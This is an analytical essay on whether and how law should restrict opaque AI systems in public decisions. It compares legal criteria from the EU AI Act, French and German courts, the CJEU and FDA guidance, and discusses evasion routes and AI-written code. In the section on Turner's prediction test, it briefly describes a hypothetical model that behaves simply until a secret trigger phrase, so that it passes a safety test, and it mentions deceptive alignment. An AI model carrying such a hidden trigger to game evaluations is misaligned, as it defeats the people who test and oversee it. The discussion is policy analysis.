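Some tasks that institutions give to language models do not need one. New York's chatbot for business owners answered questions about city rules. Lawyers could have written those answers once and had owners find the right one through a series of questions, such as whether they employ anyone and whether their staff receive tips. Owners would have found this more tedious, but it would not have invented a rule, as the chatbot did about tips.

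### One point of accuracy over a million decisions

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year. In tests, an opaque model is right 90 percent of the time and a readable one 89 percent. The agency can expect 100,000 errors a year with the opaque model and 110,000 with the readable one, so a restriction would mean wrong decisions for 10,000 more people.

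Now suppose both models have also learned a misleading pattern that the tests don't reveal, as in the asthma case. The pattern causes another 15,000 wrong decisions a year unless someone finds and removes it before launch.

| What happens to the hidden fault | Errors with the opaque model | Errors with the readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds it in either model | 115,000 | 125,000 |
| Reviewers find it in the readable model only | 115,000 | 110,000 |
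| Reviewers have an even chance of finding it in the readable model, and no chance in the opaque one | 115,000 | 117,500 on average |
| Reviewers find it in the readable model, and experiments have an even chance of revealing it in the opaque one | 107,500 on average | 110,000 |

The readable model does better only in the second row. In general, a one-point loss of accuracy is worth accepting if reading the model prevents errors in more than 1 percent of decisions, beyond those that testing and audits would have prevented. That is hard to achieve if the model is already well tested, but fairly easy if nobody would otherwise have checked it.

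Comparing the number of errors treats them all as equally harmful. If each hidden error sent a seriously ill patient home and each ordinary error meant an unnecessary night in hospital, preventing a few hundred hidden errors could justify 10,000 ordinary ones. The hidden errors may also fall on one small group, such as people with asthma, while the ordinary ones are spread across all patients.

In many of the fields where people most want inspection, a readable model loses less than a point of accuracy. For predicting reoffending, the loss may be zero, and then even a small chance of finding a fault is enough reason to prefer the readable model. In language and image recognition, the loss can be tens of points, and no plausible amount of inspection would make up for it.

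### Who would pay

A total ban would do the most harm, and much of it would fall on people who were not the subject of any institution's decision, such as a woman whose cancer a network would have detected, a cyclist hit by a human driver when a self-driving car might have stopped, and a deaf student who relies on automatic captions. Wealthier people could replace some of what they lost by paying for a second radiologist or a human interpreter, but a migrant who uses her phone to translate letters from her child's school probably could not.

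A ban limited to public decisions would do much less harm if it covered courts, welfare offices and similar agencies, which mostly use tables of facts about people. Claimants and defendants would bear any loss of accuracy, but they would also gain most from being able to challenge the rules. Taxpayers would pay for reviewers and analysts. The harm would be much greater if "public decisions" included medicine. AI Now's list of core public agencies included healthcare, so a ban that followed the list literally would take the network away from a public screening programme and leave it available in private clinics. This would harm patients who depend on public hospitals, whom the rule is intended to protect.

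A conditional ban, such as Rudin's proposal to allow an opaque system only where no interpretable one performs as well, would put more of the burden on developers. They would have to search for a good interpretable model, and some would lose the income they get from licensing a secret one. Rudin notes that there is no obvious way to profit from a three-rule list, and suggests paying its creators a lump sum. She thinks analysts' time costs little compared with the harm from a flawed model. That is reasonable for a national court system, but a small town with one analyst might give up on using a model.

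The people subject to decisions would also be worse off if the law tolerated a small loss of accuracy, and that loss can be very uneven. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors, tested on 21,574 kidneys. The system settled 93.5 percent of cases with readable rules, and the average cost of its decisions was 9.1 percent higher than with XGBoost. The increase was only 4.8 percent where both of its readable models qualified to decide, but 20 or 28 percent, depending on the model, where just one did. These harder cases were 14.2 percent of the total but accounted for about two-thirds of the extra cost. An agency could avoid that part of the cost by using the opaque model for those kidneys alone, and still settle nearly four in five cases with readable rules, but nobody could then explain the decisions to the patients waiting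 for the harder kidneys.

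## Whether the line is arbitrary

Every estimate of what a restriction would cost depends on which systems it covers. Critics say no legislature can settle this in a principled way, because near-identical programs will end up on either side of any line. Their objection runs as follows:

1. Wherever a legislature draws the line, it will separate some systems that are almost identical.
2. A law should treat like cases alike, so it needs a relevant difference between the systems it restricts and those it leaves free.
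3. The technique behind a system is not a relevant difference, because losing a loan or a benefit is equally bad whichever technique the programmers used.
4. Therefore the line is arbitrary, and legislatures should not draw it.

An extreme example illustrates the first premise. The hypothetical bank refuses loans to newer employees whose repayments would exceed 35 percent of their income. Suppose a manager chose that figure, and a training procedure at a rival bank found the same figure in the rival's loan records. The two programs could be identical, character for character. A ban on learned systems would shut down only the rival's program, but an inspector could not tell from the code which program was learned.

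Courts routinely apply the second premise. In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, considered a law on police records that treated acquitted people better than people whose cases prosecutors had dropped. The court accepted this because an acquitted person cannot face trial again for the same acts, whereas a dropped case can resume, and because that difference was related to the purpose of the records.

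The third premise is the weakest. If a restriction is meant to let people read and check the rules that govern them, then whether a system allows this is a relevant difference. The technique used to build a system is only a rough guide to whether it does. How arbitrary the line is therefore depends on the criterion used to draw it, and at least five have been proposed.

### Who wrote the rules

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for "AI systems" and general-purpose AI models. It defines AI systems as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 of the preamble, which explains the definition, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Act therefore excludes the manager's program but may cover the rival's, even though the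 two programs are identical.

Most AI systems face no requirements under the Act. Its definition of an AI system still matters because its stricter duties cover uses such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. People wrote Robodebt's averaging rule, so those duties would apparently not have applied to it.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, make the line harder to find. Paragraph 39 counts some systems as AI even though they learn nothing from data, because they reason from facts and rules that human experts encoded. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis are its example, yet paragraph 55 mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems". The guidelines also list search methods among AI techniques, but exclude a chess program that uses minimax, which searches through possible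 moves and replies.

One way to reconcile these passages is to distinguish carrying out an instruction from drawing a conclusion. Suppose doctors give an expert system two rules: fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis, and suspected meningitis calls for a lumbar puncture. A general-purpose reasoning program combines them and recommends the puncture for a patient with both symptoms, though no rule links those symptoms directly to the test. But a programmer could write the same two rules as ordinary instructions and get the same recommendation for every patient. If the law treated the two versions differently, suppliers could choose whether it applied to them by choosing which version to write.

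Authorship has some relevance because a person who writes a rule usually has a reason for it, and a court can ask her what it was. But the manager may have chosen 35 percent because another bank used it, and people who write large programs often leave before anyone asks. Authorship is also a poor guide to readability. A restriction based on it would cover the three-rule list from Florida but exempt a benefits program with thousands of interacting rules. The criterion looks stranger still when applied to code from a language model. No natural person defined that code's rules, so the exclusion in recital 12, as worded, does not cover it, even if a programmer would have written the same lines.

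### How old or how simple a system is

The Commission also uses age and performance to decide what is outside the definition. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation, and mentions linear and logistic regression. The Commission says these systems do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that many years of established use can be a sign of this. Paragraph 49 excludes, "due to its performance", a system that a basic statistical rule could match, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

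The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, criticised both passages when the Commission first published them in February 2025. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that how long people have used a system "should be irrelevant", and calls the reasoning bizarre. The ICCL also points out a contradiction between the recital, under which a system goes beyond basic data processing if it can learn, reason or model, and the Commission's claim that some systems can infer without going beyond it. In the ICCL's view, logistic regression is outside the Act only when it helps with optimisation, and inside when an agency uses it to make decisions about people. The Commission kept both passages in the version it adopted that July.

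The ICCL's reading matters because logistic regression is a common way to score people. If it were exempt everywhere because of its age, an agency could use a regression with 50,000 inputs that nobody can understand, while a new three-rule list would have to comply. Neural networks are getting old too, as banks have used them to detect card fraud since the early 1990s.

Read literally, the performance test would exempt even a large neural network if it did no better than a basic method. A network that predicted reoffending only as well as a simple statistical rule would therefore be exempt, even though a court would have the least reason to use it. The Commission probably did not intend this, since its examples are all very simple.

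Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) has a purer version of the age test. As Gillott recounts in *Death by Mangle*, an Erewhonian writer fears that machines will evolve until they drive humanity to extinction, and the writer's tract starts a civil war. The winners destroy all machines invented in the previous 271 years. They settle on that cutoff after years of arguing about a type of mangle that washerwomen use to press laundry. They finally rule that the mangle is dangerous, and 271 years is just long enough to include it in the ban.

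The Erewhonians therefore decided whether to destroy the mangle first, then chose a date to fit that decision. People can at least use the date to work out which machines to destroy, which they couldn't do with "many years."

Age would be a better criterion if it indicated a track record. A network that has been used unchanged for twenty years, with its errors counted, deserves more trust than one released last week. But a regression fitted yesterday has no track record, however old the method. Long use is also weak evidence if nobody counts the errors, as when the Post Office used Horizon for two decades while denying that its data could be wrong.

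### Whether the system revises its own rules

Courts have focused more on whether a system can change after officials approve it. The 2018 French decision concerned a law that let agencies make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The senators who challenged the law argued that some algorithms revise their own rules, so an agency could not know which rules it had applied or publish them in advance.

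The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law but read limits into it. Under paragraph 69, agencies may use an algorithm only to apply rules and criteria they have defined in advance. Paragraph 70 lists further safeguards. The agency must disclose the algorithm's main characteristics to any affected person who asks. If doing so would reveal a protected secret, the agency may not rely on the algorithm alone. On appeal, an official must review the case without relying only on the algorithm. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

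Under paragraph 71, the agency must control the system and its changes well enough to explain to the person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how the system handled her case. The court concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

A neural network frozen after training does not revise anything, so that prohibition as worded does not cover it. Nor does it cover a network that a contractor retrains every month, provided an official approves each version. Suppose two welfare offices start with the same network. One freezes it on Monday, while the other lets it update itself every Monday night. On Monday afternoon, either office would give a claimant the same answer from the same weights, and the claimant would be equally unable to understand it.

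Freezing a network still matters for safety, because a network that keeps updating itself may soon differ from the version that was tested. A ban on self-revision therefore makes sense as a way to keep test results valid, but it is a poor way to ensure that a system can give reasons for its decisions.

The French duty to explain may restrict the frozen network anyway. An agency could tell a claimant that the network considered her income, rent and work history, but that explanation would lack detail. It could add the detail by printing the millions of multiplications behind her result, but the printout would not be intelligible. The agency would also struggle to argue that it had defined the rules in advance when nobody there knew what they were. Lanna's *France* (2026) still lists the duty to explain in detail among three conditions for fully automated decisions. But the duty applies only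 when the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision, so an agency might avoid it by having a caseworker approve each result.

The EU Court of Justice considered a similar question in 2022 in case C-817/19. A 2016 directive lets police compare airline passengers' data with "pre-determined criteria", such as a last-minute ticket bought with cash on a route that drug traffickers use. An officer must review each match individually. In paragraph 194, the court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process".

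Legal scholar Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), calls this passage rather ambiguous. The passage seems to allow police to use machine learning to set the criteria under very strict conditions, but others read the ruling as a ban in practice. Gerards compares training to taking a snapshot. Developers approve the system at one moment, but the data keep changing. A system that cannot adapt therefore soon loses its value, and it is easy to lose control of one that updates itself.

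A frozen network would again escape the wording of paragraph 194, but the court also warned in paragraph 195 that AI can be so opaque that nobody can understand why a program produced a match. That is equally true of a network whose weights never change. According to EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, the court's adviser, the Advocate General, had likewise thought that an officer's review would be effective only if the officer could find out why the algorithm had flagged the passenger. A court that followed this reasoning would have to exclude frozen networks too.

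Germany's Federal Constitutional Court tied the limits on police data analysis to how intrusive it is, rather than drawing a sharp line. In February 2023 it struck down police powers in Hamburg and restricted similar ones in Hesse, where officers used a data analysis platform thousands of times a year. *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that an analysis intrudes more on people's rights when it reveals more, when it is more likely to be wrong or discriminatory, and when the connections the software makes are harder to retrace. Police need stronger grounds for more serious intrusions. For the most intrusive methods, they need a sufficiently identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. If the law limits the data and methods so tightly that officers learn only what they could have found more slowly by hand, it may be enough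 that they respect the purpose for which the data were collected.

According to bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court*, Hesse was not using AI, but the wording of its law allowed it, so the court set its standards on the assumption that police might use it. The standards do not depend on whether a system learns. The DSK (2023), the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, took the ruling to mean that complex matching by systems that do not learn can also be especially intrusive. Both a neural network whose weights no longer change and a sufficiently complicated hand-written program would count as hard to retrace.

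This approach largely answers the first premise, because two systems that differ slightly in readability usually get similar treatment. The approach is also less certain. The GFF, a civil liberties organisation involved in the 2023 case, has further complaints pending against police data analysis rules in Bavaria and Hesse.

### Whether a professional can review the basis

American law on medical software comes closer to drawing the line at whether someone can check the reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors and other health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation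 independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

In its current guidance, reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA (2026) recommends that makers meet the last criterion by identifying the inputs and describing in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. They should also describe the data and the results of clinical studies, and give the professional relevant facts about the patient, including which information is missing. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. The FDA names AI and machine learning as methods a maker might describe, so the criterion does not depend on the technique used.

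One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and other records. The developers trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The software fails the criterion because the developers do not adequately disclose the inputs, give too little detail about the data, and do not tell the doctor which factors most influenced the recommendation. The FDA does not object to the training itself.

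The criterion is nearly right, but it may be too easy for an opaque network to meet. Its maker could publish the inputs, the data and good trial results, and add a list of the factors that supposedly mattered most for each patient. If the list came from an after-the-fact explanation, the doctor might review a reason the network had not used. The guidance encourages makers to show how the logic applied to the patient, but a misleading explanation could satisfy a regulator who looked only at the paperwork.

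The FDA also considers urgency. It does not think a doctor can independently review a recommendation in an emergency, so software for urgent decisions fails its test even if the rules fit on a card. For example, the agency does not intend to regulate a program that predicts heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if the prediction were for an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this limit from one criterion to another without explaining when a decision becomes time-critical.

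The rule on signals has the same difficulty. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous monitor form a "pattern", and software that analyzes a pattern is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and gives examples instead of a numerical cutoff. For instance, software that looks for an irregular heart rhythm in five consecutive intervals between heartbeats is a device.

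These lines look arbitrary up close, but a maker whose product counts as a device can keep it by meeting the FDA's requirements for devices. A legislature that used the same criterion to ban software would need to be much more precise.

### Whether a person can predict the output

In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023), the AI researcher Alex Turner suggested a stricter test, in which developers of powerful language models would have to predict what their model will do without running it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The government would supply several hundred prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally", and the developers would have to predict which tokens the model would assign high probabilities and what those probabilities would be.

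The developers' predictions would not have to be exact. If the model gives "unlocked" a probability of 0.5 and the developers predicted 0.4, the gap on a logarithmic scale is ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. The developers would pass if their average gap across all the prompts stayed below a fixed limit. They could use other AI systems to help only if they could predict those systems too. Turner expected that nobody could pass the test without understanding the model, and that the test would reward companies for building more predictable models.

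Turner admitted that the test seemed extremely strict. Even a language model with two layers and 6.3 million weights would probably fail without a serious research effort. In June 2023 he dropped the claim that passing would be enough to make a model safe to release, and in March 2024 he withdrew his support for the proposal. He explained that he no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the theory that a model might pretend to share its developers' aims during training; he did not call the line arbitrary.

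One commenter gave the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. It might mistake a badly drawn 9 for an 8, depending on all its training images and the random numbers that started its training, so nobody can reliably predict its answer. "Such a model is illegal?" the commenter asked, and concluded that Turner was in effect calling for a ban on machine learning.

The objection works against a rule covering all opaque systems. A machine-learned digit reader in a sorting office can send a letter to the wrong street, but banning it for that reason would be absurd. The objection works less well against Turner, who had powerful language models in mind, though a rule limited to powerful models needs a second line to separate them from the rest.

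Predicting what a system will do also differs from inspecting how it works. A short program that calculates the millionth digit of pi is easy to read and check, but a person has to do the calculation to know what it will print. Anyone could predict the output of a huge network that had learned to approve every loan, even if they couldn't read any of its layers. Other commenters pointed out that a developer could pass the test with a model that behaved simply until someone typed a secret phrase, much as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests. One also noted that the test would allow a model whose developers correctly predicted that it would do harm. Turner replied that he had meant the test to measure predictability, and that safety needed other tests.

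### The five test cases under each rule

The table applies each criterion to the five test cases, as if a legislature had adopted it for all important decisions. "Restricted" means only that the system falls on the regulated side of the line. For the medical rule, the table considers only whether the professional can review the basis.

| Test case | People wrote the rules | The system is old or simple | It does not revise its own rules | A professional can review the basis | A person can predict the output |
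|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret points formula | Free | Free if long in use | Free, but the French duty to disclose may catch it | Restricted until the owner discloses the basis | Free, because its owner can predict it |
| Short rule list learned from data | Restricted | Unclear | Free | Free | Free |
| Benefits program with thousands of hand-written rules | Free, unless it counts as an expert system | Free if long in use | Free | Free if it shows which rules it applied | Free if tracing a case by hand counts |
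| Large network frozen after training | Restricted | Restricted, unless a basic method does as well | Free as worded, but the French duty to explain may catch it | Unclear | Restricted |
| Long program written by a language model | Restricted as worded | Unclear | Free, unless the model keeps rewriting it | Free if it shows which rules it applied | Free if tracing a case by hand counts |

The ban on self-revision, as worded, permits all five systems, including the one that nobody can read. The authorship test restricts the short list, even though it is the most readable of the five. The prediction test gives sensible answers for four of the systems, but it permits a secret formula because the test depends only on what the formula's developers can predict.

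A legislature could instead use the definition of an inspectable system as the legal test. This would leave the short list unrestricted, restrict the frozen network and require the owner of the points formula to disclose it. The two long programs would qualify for decisions about individuals if an expert could trace each case. The law would treat the identical bank programs the same way. But the legislature would still have to specify who counts as a competent reader and how long that reader may take, and any time limit it chose would separate some very similar systems.

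### When an arbitrary line is good enough

Most useful legal lines are partly arbitrary. EU law lets children consent to an online service's use of their data from age 16, but member states can lower the age to as little as 13. France chose 15. Children's judgement doesn't suddenly improve at 15, and a country that chose 14 would not be making a mistake. People accept the limit because judgement generally improves with age, and because testing every child's judgement would be expensive and open to abuse.

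The comparison with age limits is a good answer to the first premise of the objection, because it shows that a legislature may choose a somewhat arbitrary point on a scale that is relevant to the law's purpose. It does not justify using the wrong scale. A law could let children consent once they were 160 centimetres tall, which would be easy to check and would roughly track maturity. But it would be unfair to short teenagers, and age is just as easy to check. Technique is like height. Most unreadable systems are learned, but a regulator can check directly whether an expert can follow one.

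Age limits also work because a child cannot turn 15 early, whereas a software supplier can often move a product across a legal line without changing anything that matters. If the law exempted programs with fewer than 100 rules, a supplier could split a 180-rule program into two. If it restricted networks that update themselves, an agency could hire someone to approve the update every night without looking at it. A regulator would therefore need the power to treat connected programs as one and to ignore approvals given without real review. That power would make the law harder to evade, but suppliers would be less sure in advance what it allowed.

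How much arbitrariness people should tolerate depends on what happens to those just over the line. A French 14-year-old needs a parent's agreement for at most another year. A company that narrowly fails the FDA's test faces more regulation, and German police who use a less traceable method need stronger grounds. A ban would take the product away altogether, so it would need a clearer boundary or some way to apply for an exemption.

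A legislature could set the maximum number of rules by experiment. It might give experienced reviewers programs of different lengths, each with one planted error, and a time limit. Suppose they found the error in nine out of ten programs with 20 rules, seven out of ten with 100, and two out of ten with 500. A limit of 100 rules would still be a compromise, but it would be based on what reviewers can do. A supplier whose program had 101 rules could reasonably object to the limit, but could usually comply by removing a rule.

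## Whether a restriction would last

A supplier who can comply by deleting one rule has little reason to fight a limit, but one who stands to lose a whole product may lobby against it or look for a way around it. Critics therefore doubt that a restriction on opaque systems would survive. Some think that people who give up these systems will lose out to people who keep them. Others expect people to pretend to comply, or think that readable software will itself grow until nobody understands it. (Progress in reading networks could also move some systems across the line, but that would make the restriction less necessary rather than defeat it.)

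### Competition from people who keep opaque systems

Suppose an insurer covers two equally large groups of drivers. Each driver in one group costs £400 a year in claims, and each driver in the other costs £600. The insurer's readable model cannot tell the groups apart, so the insurer charges everyone £500 and breaks even. A rival's neural network can tell them apart, and the rival offers the cheaper drivers cover for £450. They switch. The first insurer loses half its customers because the rival's predictions are modestly better, and it loses £100 a year on each remaining driver until it raises its price.

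This is a serious problem for a company that abstains alone, but much less so if a law binds both insurers, because then neither has the network. A government can also apply its rules to foreign suppliers who sell in its market, as the EU does with the AI Act, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Exporters are harder to protect. A European drug company that could not use neural networks to search for new molecules would have to compete abroad with American and Chinese companies that could.

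The argument that competition would undo a restriction is strongest in defence. If one country's air defences use a neural network to recognise incoming drones, a neighbour that relies on slower hand-written software may lose a war. The neighbour could propose that both countries give up such networks, but it would have trouble checking that the other had done so, because satellite photographs don't show software. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

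Courts, benefits offices and election authorities have no competitors of this kind. A court in Lyon that uses a readable points score does not lose defendants to a court in Milan that uses a network. The Lyon court may spend more or make more mistakes, and a finance minister may complain. But these disadvantages stay roughly the same however many other courts adopt networks, whereas the insurer's losses grow with every customer its rival takes.

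### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They require documentation and human oversight where systems affect matters such as jobs, credit or public benefits, but they do not forbid opaque systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force six days before the duties were due to apply, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

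*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the official reasons for the new timetable were partly practical: member states were late in choosing the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Consultations found that these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission also wanted to make European companies more competitive, and cited a report that blamed excessive regulation for holding them back. It estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Several business representatives had asked for later dates, while campaign groups and members of the public disputed the need for them.

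The postponement shows that pressure can delay a restriction before it takes effect. It is weaker evidence about competition, because companies would have struggled to comply without the missing standards even if they had no foreign rivals. The delay also covered uses where competition hardly matters, such as systems that help decide who receives public benefits. These got the same extra 16 months as hiring software because the same part of the Act covers both. A legislature that wants a restriction on its own agencies to last would do better to put it in a separate law, which industry would have less reason to oppose.

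Delay can also have permanent effects. Cuatrecasas notes that under the amended Act, a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could therefore release a hiring system in November 2027 and sell it to employers for years.

Outright prohibitions fared better than duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the same regulation added two prohibited practices, involving sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. Parliament and the member states also rejected a proposal to tie the high-risk deadline to the arrival of standards and chose fixed dates instead, so another postponement would need another law.

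### Copying a network into rules

A supplier allowed to sell only rules can turn a network into rules. The two-unit loan network from the earlier example is easy to convert. If an applicant has one missed payment and one year in her job, the network refuses the loan when repayments would exceed 25 percent of her income. If she has two years in the job, the limit is about 43 percent. Each combination of missed payments and years in the job has one limit, so 5 × 11 = 55 rules reproduce the network exactly for applicants with zero to four missed payments and zero to ten whole years in the job.

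An exact copy of a large network would need far too many rules. Even 40 yes-or-no facts about each applicant give about a trillion combinations. The supplier could instead run the network on millions of invented applications, record its answers, and fit branching questions to them. The result might have 200,000 rules and agree with the network 95 percent of the time.

An inspector could follow any one applicant through these rules but could not check every rule. She would have good reason to suspect a copy, since the rules would contain thousands of slightly different limits and nobody could explain why one was 43 percent and the next 41. She could ask for the policy behind each rule, as aviation regulators do for each line of code. But the supplier might have a language model write 200,000 justifications, so she would do better to pick 50 rules at random and ask the bank's managers to defend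 them in person.

If the copy had only a few rules with rounded limits, it might be indistinguishable from one that a manager wrote. But there would be little to object to, because the rules would decide each case and an applicant could work out her own result by reading them. This kind of evasion defeats a restriction based on who wrote the rules, or one that allows rule lists of any length, but not a requirement that a competent reader can check the rules.

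### Consulting a chatbot in private

An official who secretly uses an opaque system is harder to catch. Suppose a caseworker types a claimant's details into a chatbot on her own phone, receives the answer "refuse", and writes the reasons herself. Her file would look the same as one from a caseworker who thought about the claim, and logs on office computers would not record her use of the chatbot.

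An inspector might detect chatbot use from a pattern across many files. If caseworkers who work without chatbots agree with a particular chatbot in 80 percent of cases, an office would agree with it in about 320 of 400 cases, and chance would rarely move that figure by more than about 16. Chance would not plausibly explain 388 agreements. The staff might still be innocent, because unusually good caseworkers and a good chatbot would often reach the same correct answer. The inspector would also have to guess which chatbot the staff used and what they asked it, and she could not identify which decisions it had influenced.

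The restriction would still give the claimant in this office written reasons, and a tribunal could overturn the decision if the reasons did not support it. But she is worse off if the chatbot tends to turn down people with foreign names and the caseworker then looks for a missing document to justify each refusal. Every letter might be correct, because most files have something missing. An auditor could find this bias by counting refusals in each group, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model. Managers could also question caseworkers about randomly chosen decisions, so that caseworkers would at least have to understand the reasons they had signed.

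### Code that nobody has read

The language models that caseworkers are tempted to use also write ordinary software, faster than people can read it. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner had copies of Anthropic's model Claude translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that the translation took 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

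At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The final change added just over a million lines. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then watched the output for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the instructions rather than the code. Two other copies of Claude, instructed to find faults, reviewed every piece of code. Before accepting the result, he required it to pass all of Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. He compared "a lot of the code" with the original himself, but not all of it. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need roughly two working years to read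 a million lines.

GitHub took longer to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new version has over 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer, Stephen Toub, drove most of the work with a team behind him. The rewrite took about three weeks of his time and $120,000 in AI fees, and he estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The team replaced one component at a time and kept releasing the product throughout. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) counts 128 batches of changes, an average of over 6,000 lines each. Toub's colleagues reviewed the work, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) says that no human read all 800,000 lines.

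The new code may well be better than the old. Sumner knows of 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed, while the new version of Bun corrects 128 faults in the previous one. But most of the 19 came from lines that look alike in the two languages but behave differently. In one case, a line both checked a result and updated a list. Rust removes that kind of check from the version that users receive, so the update disappeared too. Someone could easily have missed this even when comparing the two programs line by line.

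Both projects also had the advantage of replacing an existing program. As Engineer's Codex explains, the old program serves as a specification, so agents can check the new one against it, though they may miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. A new government benefits program could be checked only against the statute. *Technological Due Process*, Citron's article on Colorado, shows how badly people can translate a statute into code even without AI.

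Governments may still be tempted to replace their old systems this way. Microsoft advertised a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernise such large systems in months, and warns that board members in government and finance would love to believe it. Sumner has since worked faster than Microsoft's goal, but he knew the old program thoroughly and had an excellent set of tests, which many public agencies lack for their systems.

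A system meets the definition of inspectable if a competent outsider could read its code and trace a case, even if nobody has done so. That is enough for the argument about reasons, because a claimant's lawyer can hire a programmer after a refusal to find the rule responsible. The safety argument requires someone to read the system before it is used. Doctors found the asthma rule because they read the model before any hospital used it. The argument about self-rule requires people who have studied the code well enough to change it.

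AI reviewers can help with some of this. When one of Sumner's reviewers found code that would free the same memory twice, it identified the lines and explained the problem, and a programmer could confirm that in minutes. But if the reviewers report no faults, a person has no comparable way to confirm that there are none. An agency that certified code because AI reviewers found no faults would be relying on an opaque system, even though the code itself was readable.

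A law could require named officials to read the rules in a decision program before an agency uses it, and to take responsibility for them afterwards. This would limit programs to a size that staff can read. Most of Bun's million lines of code deal with files, networks and memory, and a program for calculating benefits could keep its legal rules in a much smaller part of the code. Agencies would still be under constant pressure to skim, because they would receive the code in a day and might need months to read it.

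### Germany's ruling on voting machines

In Germany, one legal demand for checkable computation has lasted more than 17 years. About two million people in five states could vote on electronic machines in the 2005 federal election. The machines, made by the Dutch company Nedap, stored votes only in electronic memory and counted them at the end of the day. Two voters challenged the use of the machines, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled it unconstitutional in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*, but let the election result stand.

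The court based its reasoning on the constitution's commitments to democracy, a republic and the rule of law. It held that because elections transfer power from the people to parliament, citizens must be able to see for themselves that the transfer was honest, and so must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". It also noted that a fault or fraud in one program could affect every machine that used it, whereas falsifying paper ballots on that scale would take much more effort and would probably be detected.

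Official testing did not satisfy the court. A government institute had examined sample machines, but the interior ministry refused to publish the test reports because of Nedap's trade secrets. One of the voters objected that nobody could tell whether the program in a polling station matched the approved sample. The machines could display checksums, numbers calculated from a program to reveal changes to it. But the machines' own software calculated them, so an altered program could have displayed the expected numbers.

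Publishing the source code would not have been enough either, because only specialists could assess it. The court's standard is much stricter than inspectability, which allows people to rely on an expert. The court could demand so much because there is a simple alternative way to vote that everybody understands.

The ruling allows voting computers as long as people can check the result. The court said a machine could print a paper record for each voter to check before the vote becomes final, and officials could count the paper if anyone doubted the result. The court's reasoning also seems to allow an opaque system to read and count marked ballots, provided that people can recount them by hand.

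The Library of Congress, in *Germany* (2009), thought the ruling might keep voting machines out of future German elections. So far it has, and Germans have voted on paper in all five federal elections since, most recently in February 2025. The constitution does not generally ban such machines, according to *Voting machines*, a page by the Federal Returning Officer, who oversees these elections. But nobody has had much reason to introduce machines with a paper record, since paper ballots work well without them. EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* reports that Ireland and the Netherlands also stopped using electronic voting, the Netherlands after hackers tampered with similar machines in 2006.

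### Technologies that societies have held back

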